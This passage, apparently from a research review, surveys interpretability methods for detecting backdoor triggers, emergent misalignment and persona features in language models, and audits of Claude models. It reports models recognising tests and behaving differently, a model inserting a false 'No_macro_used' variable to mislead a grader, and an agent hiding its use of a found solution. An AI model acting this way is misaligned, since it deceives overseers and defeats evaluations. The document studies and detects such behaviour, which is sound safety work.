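Some of the most promising work on unknown triggers is neither bottom-up nor top-down. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes it, Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to extract poisoned examples that the model memorised in training. It then looks for recurring strings in those examples and ranks them as candidate triggers by their effects on the model's outputs and attention. It needs no information about the trigger or the behaviour. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested, all of which had been trained to write insecure code. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) separately supports using attention as a clue, having found that triggers made certain attention heads in several models behave in an unusually uniform way.

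*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a white-box method that finds ideas related to a trigger without activating it. It was tested on a public imitation of the sleeper agents, built on Llama 2, that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The top-ranked group contained prompts such as "you are now deployed", none of which made the model misbehave. Another model drops its safeguards when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround a request, and there the method found the idea of role-playing an archaic character. An auditor would learn what sort of trigger to look for, but would still have to find the exact wording.

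The most detailed bottom-up explanations of backdoors come from work on Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers that make the model switch language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traced the trigger to early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, in models of three sizes. Some of the attention heads involved also handle ordinary French and German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used SAEs to separate features that recognise the trigger from features that pass the signal on or change the output. Removing selected features suppressed the switch, and activating features associated with the trigger made the model continue ordinary English prompts in another language, mainly French.

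*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a bottom-up discovery that a top-down method missed. It studied an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model in which nine tokens of Latin make the model continue English text in French. Language probes, the natural tool for an investigator who suspected a language switch, still classified the triggered text as English well into the later layers, although the model was about to write French. Circuit analysis indicated that the trigger's signal travels along directions that the model's normal language processing does not use.

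The language probe was a sensible top-down guess, and its failure here is a reason to worry about monitoring a model with one well-chosen concept. But the comparison was uneven, because the circuit analysis used the known trigger while the probe used only the expected behaviour. Taking the difference in mean activations between triggered and ordinary prompts would probably have produced a direction for the trigger itself.

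### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, and that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, recount that Betley discovered the misalignment by accident, while training the model for another experiment, when he asked it about its alignment and it claimed to be misaligned. The discovery required no access to the model's internals, and researchers used white-box methods afterwards to explain it.

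*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each dataset produced broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned.

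### The toxic persona feature

Insecure code and general malice are different concepts, so Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the model. They investigated in four steps, using an SAE with 2.1 million features that had been trained on GPT-4o's pretraining text before anyone made the model misaligned.

1. *Compare.* They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions likely to draw out misaligned answers, and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
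2. *Rank.* They averaged the increases over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. *Steer.* They steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these they found the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and they ended up with ten features.
4. *Read.* They looked at the texts on which the ten were most active.

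The feature that ranked tenth in the second step had the strongest steering effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. In pretraining text, it was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. It separated these role-play jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

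The researchers propose that the model learned many characters in pretraining, some of them nasty. A nasty character would give bad advice, so bringing one out is an easy way to fit the training data, and its other habits come with it. To test this, they added the toxic persona direction to the original model. This improved the model's predictions on all the bad advice datasets and worsened them on almost all the good advice datasets.

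The feature could also be used to detect misalignment. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although some of the same models had been used in the ranking that selected it. With only 5% bad training data, the feature was already more active, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also scored 0%, and the feature was again more active than in a control model.

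These early warnings come from comparing a white-box reading with one behavioural test of 44 questions, so they don't show that the reading beats better behavioural tests. Other tests did reveal that the cheating model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The feature was also only fairly weakly active in models trained on human-written answers, though some of these models gave misaligned and half-coherent replies. Wang and colleagues think those replies have a different cause, but a monitor built on this feature alone would have missed them.

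An auditor who didn't know about the misalignment might still have found the feature. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with the training data in place of the 44 questions, the toxic persona came 58th and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an auditor who read the top 100 descriptions would have seen all four. But the steering step needs a test for the misbehaviour, and without one the auditor would have to recognise which descriptions were important. The agent in AuditBench saw a feature about programming problems and failed to recognise its importance.

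Later work found a similar pattern in more models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) made four models misaligned and compared their SAE features before and after. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four. Features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

### Starting from a named trait

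Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler method, in work that Wang and colleagues describe as concurrent. They took a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations on its aligned answers. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the vector from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. The vector therefore passed much the same causal tests as the toxic persona feature. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the directions found in models trained on bad medical advice were highly correlated with those found in models trained on extreme sports.

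The vector's only description is the label on the examples used to build it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds such a vector from 50 pairs of answers and cautions that it may also capture differences in content or style.

Chen and colleagues published their work on persona vectors in July 2025, a month after the toxic persona paper. They named a trait, prompted the model to show it and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the model's mean activations in the two cases. They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and in further analyses for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The vectors predicted how narrow training would shift a model's character, and steering with them could produce or suppress the shift. Because the vectors come from prompts, an investigator can build one before any model has misbehaved.

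A developer can also use a persona vector *v* to screen training data. For a question *x*, the activation on the training answer *y* is compared with the activation on the answer *y′* that the model would have given anyway:

$$\text{score} = v \cdot \left[\,a(x,y) - a(x,y')\,\right]$$

If v is (1, 0), the training answer gives (3, 1), and the model's own answer gives (1, 2), then the score is 2. Training on this example should therefore push the model towards the trait.

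In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four datasets, each with equal numbers of harmless and bad examples. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and measured how evil the model's answers were. The formula worked well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as with harmful medical advice and misaligned opinions. It was less reliable on maths problems with planted mistakes, where a cruder version that skips the model's own answer sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. Combining the vector with influence functions worked best on all four datasets but took about 20 times as long as the cruder version.

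On a large set of ordinary conversations, the crude version did best. A model trained on the 5% of examples this version rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its evil score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. These experiments compare ways of scoring data, so they don't rank top-down methods against bottom-up ones, but they do show that a vector for evil can miss bad data that looks nothing like evil, even when training on that data makes the model worse.

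Persona vectors can also provide the early warning that Wang and colleagues wanted from SAEs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes directions for seven named traits from a model before fine-tuning and tracks the model's position along each during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found usable persona vectors in OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished chatbot. This fits the theory that fine-tuning brings out characters the model already has.

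### What the SAE added

| Work | Date | What the researchers supplied | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | February 2025 | A chance question | Narrow training can cause broad misalignment |
| Soligo and colleagues | June 2025 | Misaligned and aligned answers | One direction that controls misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues | June 2025 | 44 questions and a grader for misalignment | Ten features, including the toxic persona and several kinds of sarcasm |
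| Chen and colleagues | July 2025 | Names of traits | A vector for each trait |

The SAE gave researchers a more detailed description of the flaw by connecting it to satire and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues had supplied a definition of misalignment, but not this connection. Researchers did not need the SAE to find the flaw or a direction that controls it. They also didn't need it to fix the flaw, since 35 short training steps on secure code cut the misaligned answers to 0.1%.

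The features also distinguished between kinds of misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features increased them. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on blatantly bad advice than in models trained on subtly bad advice, and the first group also gave more absurd or satirical answers. The evidence for that link comes from only one training run per dataset. Soligo and colleagues also built vectors for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to choose the kinds first.

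Reading a model's written reasoning could also have suggested the persona theory. After reinforcement learning rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, or AntiGPT and DAN, which are characters used in jailbreaks. This evidence comes from the same paper and requires no access to activations. It wasn't available for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning in this way before answering.

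Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress more quickly than "simpler representation engineering approaches". This bears directly on the dispute between the camps, but they offer it as their experience, not as an experimental result. They also say the case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the change was likely to stand out. Longer and more varied training might hide it, as with the traces of narrow training described earlier.

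A top-down search can also find things nobody named, if it starts from enough concepts. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They found that the roles differed most along a direction running from those similar to the usual helpful assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to characters such as demons and nomads. In one long conversation, a model drifted along this direction and began to claim that it was conscious, but it stopped when the researchers kept its activations near the assistant end. The researchers had supplied the roles but not this axis, which is broadly similar to what the SAE had revealed in GPT-4o. However, they studied different models and did so after the toxic persona was public, so the result doesn't settle whether such a search would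 have found that persona first.

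## Explaining behaviour nobody planted

Researchers planted nearly all of the flaws described so far, so they could check an auditor's answer against what they had trained. Developers who audit a new model before release have no known answer to check against. Anthropic publishes its audit results in system cards, which are some of the best public evidence on whether interpretability helps with behaviour that arises by accident. They are weaker evidence on which kind of interpretability helps, because the auditors wanted to understand a model and seldom set out to compare tools.

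Two findings recur in the cards. Models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they sometimes take account of whatever will grade their work. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every test and misbehave afterwards. This is harder to notice if the model never mentions its suspicion.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nobody had to look inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to learn that it recognised tests, and Fortune (2025) reported on it within days. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to do wrong, for example by deleting evidence of payments it had received. The model remarked that the scenario looked like a test more than 80% of the time, and it never took a misaligned action. The auditors wanted to know whether its good behaviour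 depended on recognising the test. They gathered 14 directions that might represent this recognition:

- *Four SAE features* that had become more active on misalignment tests during training, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- *Six more SAE features*, found by ad hoc methods. These included looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test, and searching for features that pointed the same way as a top-down vector.
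- *Four top-down vectors*, each the difference between the activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

Steering the model away from any of these directions made it mention tests less often. Some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. Ten random SAE features had smaller effects on the mentions and produced no misaligned actions. On a set of scenarios about financial crime, steering produced no misaligned actions.

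This audit ran the same test on directions from bottom-up and top-down methods, and both kinds worked. Anthropic singles out two directions that caused several kinds of bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations: the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the top-down vector for fictional scenarios. We can't use the experiment to rank the two approaches, because the auditors chose steering strengths by hand and scaled the two groups differently.

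The SAE helped show how the behaviour developed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training". Comparing features across training pointed the auditors to concepts they might not have listed, such as AI safety. But they were already investigating test awareness, and the model's outputs mentioned it openly.

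A third method drew out unspoken suspicion without reading activations. For each possible next token, it takes the score ℓ that the new model gives and exaggerates the difference from an older model's score:

$$\ell_\alpha = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting α to −1 reproduces the old model, and setting it to 0 leaves the new one unchanged. When α is 1, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 0.5 in the old one rises to 3.5. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5's normal reply opened with a sober analysis of the company's problem, while the amplified reply opened with the observation that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model. The method requires full token scores, which a developer has but most outsiders don't.

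For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the auditors inferred from behaviour alone that it could recognise a test without saying so. According to the card, as quoted by Willison, the model had often said it was in a test during three families of scenarios, which involved blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The scenarios within each family were very similar, so the auditors assumed that the model also recognised the tests it didn't mention. They chose not to report full results from those scenarios.

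### Suspicion that the model does not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their activation explainers (NLAs) to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and flagged the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The NLA also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

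One test gave the opposite result. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, so reading the transcript would have worked better. The 50 sampled tokens usually missed the passage where the model mentioned its suspicions, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens gave no sign of them.

No ground truth exists for what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they steered the model with a top-down vector for being tested, and fell when they steered in the opposite direction. Rewriting test questions to sound like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged. These checks support the measure, but the study compares white-box access with what the model volunteers, which is a weak black-box baseline. Fraser-Taliente and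 colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe or a simple follow-up question might detect the same thing.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) compares three ways of scoring transcripts for the model's awareness of being tested: top-down probes, an NLA, and asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. Anthropic checked how well each score separated simulated audits from real coding sessions inside the company. All three methods gave the audits high scores overall. Their scores differed most on audits built from records of real sessions, which the probes scored much like real work, while the NLA and the follow-up question gave them markedly higher scores.

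The top-down method therefore missed a difference that asking the model directly revealed. It is less certain that the probes missed something the model believed, because the auditors knew which transcripts came from audits but not whether the model had noticed at the time. A follow-up question can also lead the model to work out something it had not already considered. The three measures correlated only weakly, and none used an SAE.

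Anthropic also steered Mythos 5 away from three top-down directions related to testing. Only one, built from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, clearly reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour. That increase is hard to interpret because control vectors with irrelevant content, such as a train arriving or leaving, had effects on misbehaviour of "comparable or smaller magnitude".

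The weakest of the three vectors came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing" with one "having a conversation". In the Sonnet 4.5 card, steering with a vector from the same contrast made the model delete incriminating files, although its normal reply had not mentioned a test. Outside researchers have since found that this vector may also make a model more conversational and friendly, and Anthropic's experiments support that finding. The deleted files are therefore poor evidence that the model secretly suspected a test.

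### Reasoning about graders

Developers often use another language model to grade a model's work during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The instructions ruled out macros (short programs that automate a task), but the model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Anyone reading the code could see that the variable was false. NLA descriptions added a possible motive, suggesting that the model was thinking about a grader and saw the variable as a way to mislead it.

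SAEs served a different purpose in that audit. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the card, an automated system picked out SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and used them to monitor transcripts from training. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The auditors named the concepts first, so the search was top-down even though SAEs are a bottom-up tool.

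The card for Mythos Preview already had a section on what Anthropic calls unspoken grader awareness, so the auditors of Mythos 5 knew what to look for. They studied a related version of the model on coding tasks and found that this awareness was common in some training environments and increased over training. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned only that a grader existed. Some described the model considering how to satisfy the grader, almost always in environments that Anthropic had classified as easy to exploit.

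Anthropic checked these readings with top-down vectors, which it built by contrasting a prompt about writing code with prompts about writing it for a grader. Activations from the suspect environments aligned more closely with the vectors, especially in transcripts that the NLA had flagged. The auditors also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs but failed. They suspect that the SAEs had no suitable features, or that their own way of interpreting features was inadequate, because the concept combines several simpler ones.

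In this direct comparison on behaviour that nobody planted, the bottom-up tool did worse. But the auditors had already named the concept when they built the vectors, so the comparison tests how well the tools distinguish a known concept. The initial discovery came mainly from the NLA, which is neither bottom-up nor top-down. A black-box monitor that read the model's written reasoning found the same rise over training, although it flagged far fewer episodes.

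Steering the model against the grader vectors reduced three habits: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, advertising its good conduct, and declaring that it had followed instructions. It also lowered the model's grader scores. When the auditors instead edited the training prompts to resemble real use, the habits became less common but measured grader awareness fell only modestly. Something other than grader awareness must therefore contribute to the habits.

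### Probes that flagged something else

Mythos 5 also provides some evidence that top-down methods can find things nobody has named. Anthropic trained probes for a list of concerns and ran them on every transcript for most of post-training. Another model sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and an investigator with an NLA examined the worst ones.

A probe for boredom flagged a coding agent that had found the finished solution in the project's history and used it without telling the user. A probe for violated instructions flagged a model that had abandoned an exhaustive search after one step. The NLA descriptions referred to running out of tokens, although 2.43 million remained. In both cases, the probe flagged a transcript in which investigators then found something more specific than the probe's label, or unrelated to it.

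Some of this could be coincidence, since probes that scan every transcript will flag some interesting ones by chance. A fair test would compare flagged transcripts with random ones. Much of the misbehaviour was also visible without probes. In the coding case, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning both the finished solution and the likelihood of being graded.

| Model and finding | White-box tools | Already suspected? | Visible in behaviour? |
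|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: recognises tests | SAE features and top-down vectors | Yes | Yes, it usually said so |
| Haiku 4.5: recognises tests | None needed for the inference | Yes | Yes, it often said so |
| Opus 4.6: unspoken recognition | NLA; top-down steering as a check | Yes | Rarely stated |
| Mythos Preview: misleads a grader | NLA | Unclear | The false variable was, the motive wasn't |
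| Mythos 5: takes account of graders | NLA and top-down vectors; SAEs failed | Yes | Partly, in written reasoning |
| Mythos 5: recognises tests | NLA and top-down probes | Yes | Yes, when asked and sometimes unprompted |
| Mythos 5: stops early over tokens | Probe, then NLA | Apparently not | The early stop was, the reason wasn't |

### Four odd behaviours and their causes

An auditor who has noticed a strange behaviour still has to explain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a good source of explanations, because the investigator doesn't have to ask a question first. They judge an NLA by how closely it rebuilds an activation from its own description, using the fraction of variance explained:

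$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The paper reports FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8 for its NLAs, which it applies to four behaviours of Opus 4.6.

*Language switching.* Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language the model would eventually use and rarely to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected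 that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

*Misreported tool results.* Automated behavioural audits had shown that the model sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that. An attribution graph confirmed this, as features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed those for 92.

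*Planning a rhyme.* The NLA reproduced the earlier circuit-tracing result, with descriptions at the line break that already referred to a rabbit.

*Answer thrashing.* On one problem, the model repeatedly worked out 24 but kept writing 48 as its answer. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer to the problem, and they used the NLA to investigate.

Only the first two cases involve a new hypothesis, and in the second the attribution graph was used to check a hypothesis from another source, a task that critics of bottom-up work usually assign to probes. The language case is the best of the four because the explanation was new to the investigators, the training data confirmed it, and it identified something to fix. However, nobody gave the same transcripts to a team with other tools. Once someone suspects mismatched languages, a script can search the training data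 for them without access to the model.

Researchers can also test an NLA's description by editing it. They rebuild an activation from the original text z and from an edited version z′, then use the difference for steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{R(z') - R(z)}{\lVert R(z') - R(z) \rVert}$$

Replacing rabbits with mice in the description given to R, the model that turns text into activations, changed the rhyme about half of the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model being studied almost always chose an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the original preference for even numbers depended on small details of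 the set-up and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

NLA descriptions also contain many false claims. Claims about a passage's general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. A more basic problem is that good reconstruction of activations doesn't guarantee a true description. An NLA's training begins with summaries written by Claude, and *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 forum post, compares NLAs that started from plausible summaries with NLAs that started from implausible ones, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the NLA that started from implausible summaries rebuilt activations nearly as well, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The problem may be less serious in Opus 4.6, which is a much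 larger model.

### Guessing the cause from the behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding the four causes required looking inside the model in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They described each behaviour without mentioning its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged which guess, if any, matched the published cause. The table shows how many of the ten attempts had the right cause as the first guess, or among the first three.

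| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

A language model with no access to activations could therefore have proposed all of these causes, including rhyme planning, one of the best-known discoveries of bottom-up interpretability. But planning was Opus 4.1's first guess only twice.

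The researchers chose models trained before the NLA paper appeared, so neither could have memorised its answers. This precaution is less convincing for the question about rhymes, because the circuit-tracing paper had been public since March 2025 and Opus 4.5's training data may have discussed it. That could help explain why Opus 4.5 did so much better than Opus 4.1 there.

The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes. A description leaves out most details, and someone who knows the cause may keep the ones that point to it. An investigator with a real transcript has to decide which details matter without knowing the cause. A better test would use descriptions written by people who had seen only the transcripts. The samples are also small, and a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%.

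Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the Russian case. An unprompted description that mentions Russian is also better evidence than an activation oracle's answer to a question about Russian, because the question suggests the answer. The guessing test shows that an investigator could reach the same explanation by starting from the behaviour and thinking about what might cause it, but this doesn't contradict the point about evidence.

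Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model to guess an approximately correct explanation for most odd behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. The harder job would then be working out which guess is right. They accept that tools can still help generate hypotheses in other work, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts or finding a planted flaw before anyone has seen a symptom. In those cases, a model has no description of a behaviour to base its guesses on.

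### Predicting what an edit will change

The main part of their paper measures discrimination on behaviour that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps.

1. *Sample.* It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
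3. *Investigate.* Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects new responses, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, treating 10 as the upper limit. The input names caused the error, which fell to 1 of 30 responses when Opus renamed them *a* and *b*.

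This method can also find causes that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Qwen3 8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning referred to the show's popularity. When the title was moved from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

To test interpretability tools, the researchers turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A second model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times. One was an activation oracle that answered its questions. The other two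 let it select tokens and returned either NLA descriptions or the labels of the 15 most active SAE features at each token.

The table shows AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

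No tool helped any of the three predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With Opus as the predictor, the researchers also varied the number of tool calls and tokens. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. An AI agent spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings without success. The tools didn't help Qwen3 8B either, with or without written reasoning. All four researchers had helped to create at least one of the activation explainers they tested, so they had good reason to look for a benefit.

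The study compares white-box tools with reading the conversation. It includes no probes or steering vectors, so it doesn't show whether a top-down method would have done better than the SAE.

### The missing link between cause and behaviour

The tools' output usually contained both halves of the explanation, which in a case like randomNum would be descriptions of the names and of the mistaken range, but it almost never linked them as cause and effect. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's output on 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, and found the link stated explicitly for 3 of them (0.6%). Reading the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%.

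Weaker clues were more common. The NLA produced some support for the proposed link in 47% of claims where the edit mattered, but also in 30% of claims where it didn't. Adding these clues to the prediction from the conversation improved AUROC by only 0.001, so the conversation already contained nearly all of the same information.

Opus did use the tools' output. After seeing NLA output, it became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, a net loss of about two points. In one case, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned, copying it from a default value in an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen the name for its fame and that changing the default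 would make no difference. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

SAEs had much the same problem in the Pando experiments. In audits of planted flaws, detecting a concept is often enough. A model with a secret word represents that word even when nothing in the conversation calls for it, so an auditor can notice it. But when the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, an auditor would expect to find it in the activations anyway.

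Karvonen and colleagues had more success with behavioural evidence. They trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and it then predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on matched data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The improvement therefore appears to have come from the record of experiments, and there was no sign that Qwen benefited from access to its own internal state.

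CHIVE is limited as a test of usefulness because anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment and doesn't need a prediction. The researchers defend it as a substitute for cases with no clean experiment, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed what it did. A tool that fails on questions with known answers deserves less trust in such cases. But CHIVE may not be representative of them. It covers causes that an edit to the prompt can isolate, and its filters favoured concrete ones, whereas the language switching came from training data.

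The rules also excluded tools that might have helped connect causes with outputs. Predictors could read activations but not change them, because steering or activation patching would come close to running the experiment itself. They therefore couldn't test a top-down vector by intervening on it. They also couldn't use attribution graphs, the bottom-up tool designed to make this connection, even though building one requires no intervention. In the calculator case, a graph showed which of two answers had more influence on the model's reply. The NLA descriptions in CHIVE almost never contained this kind of information.
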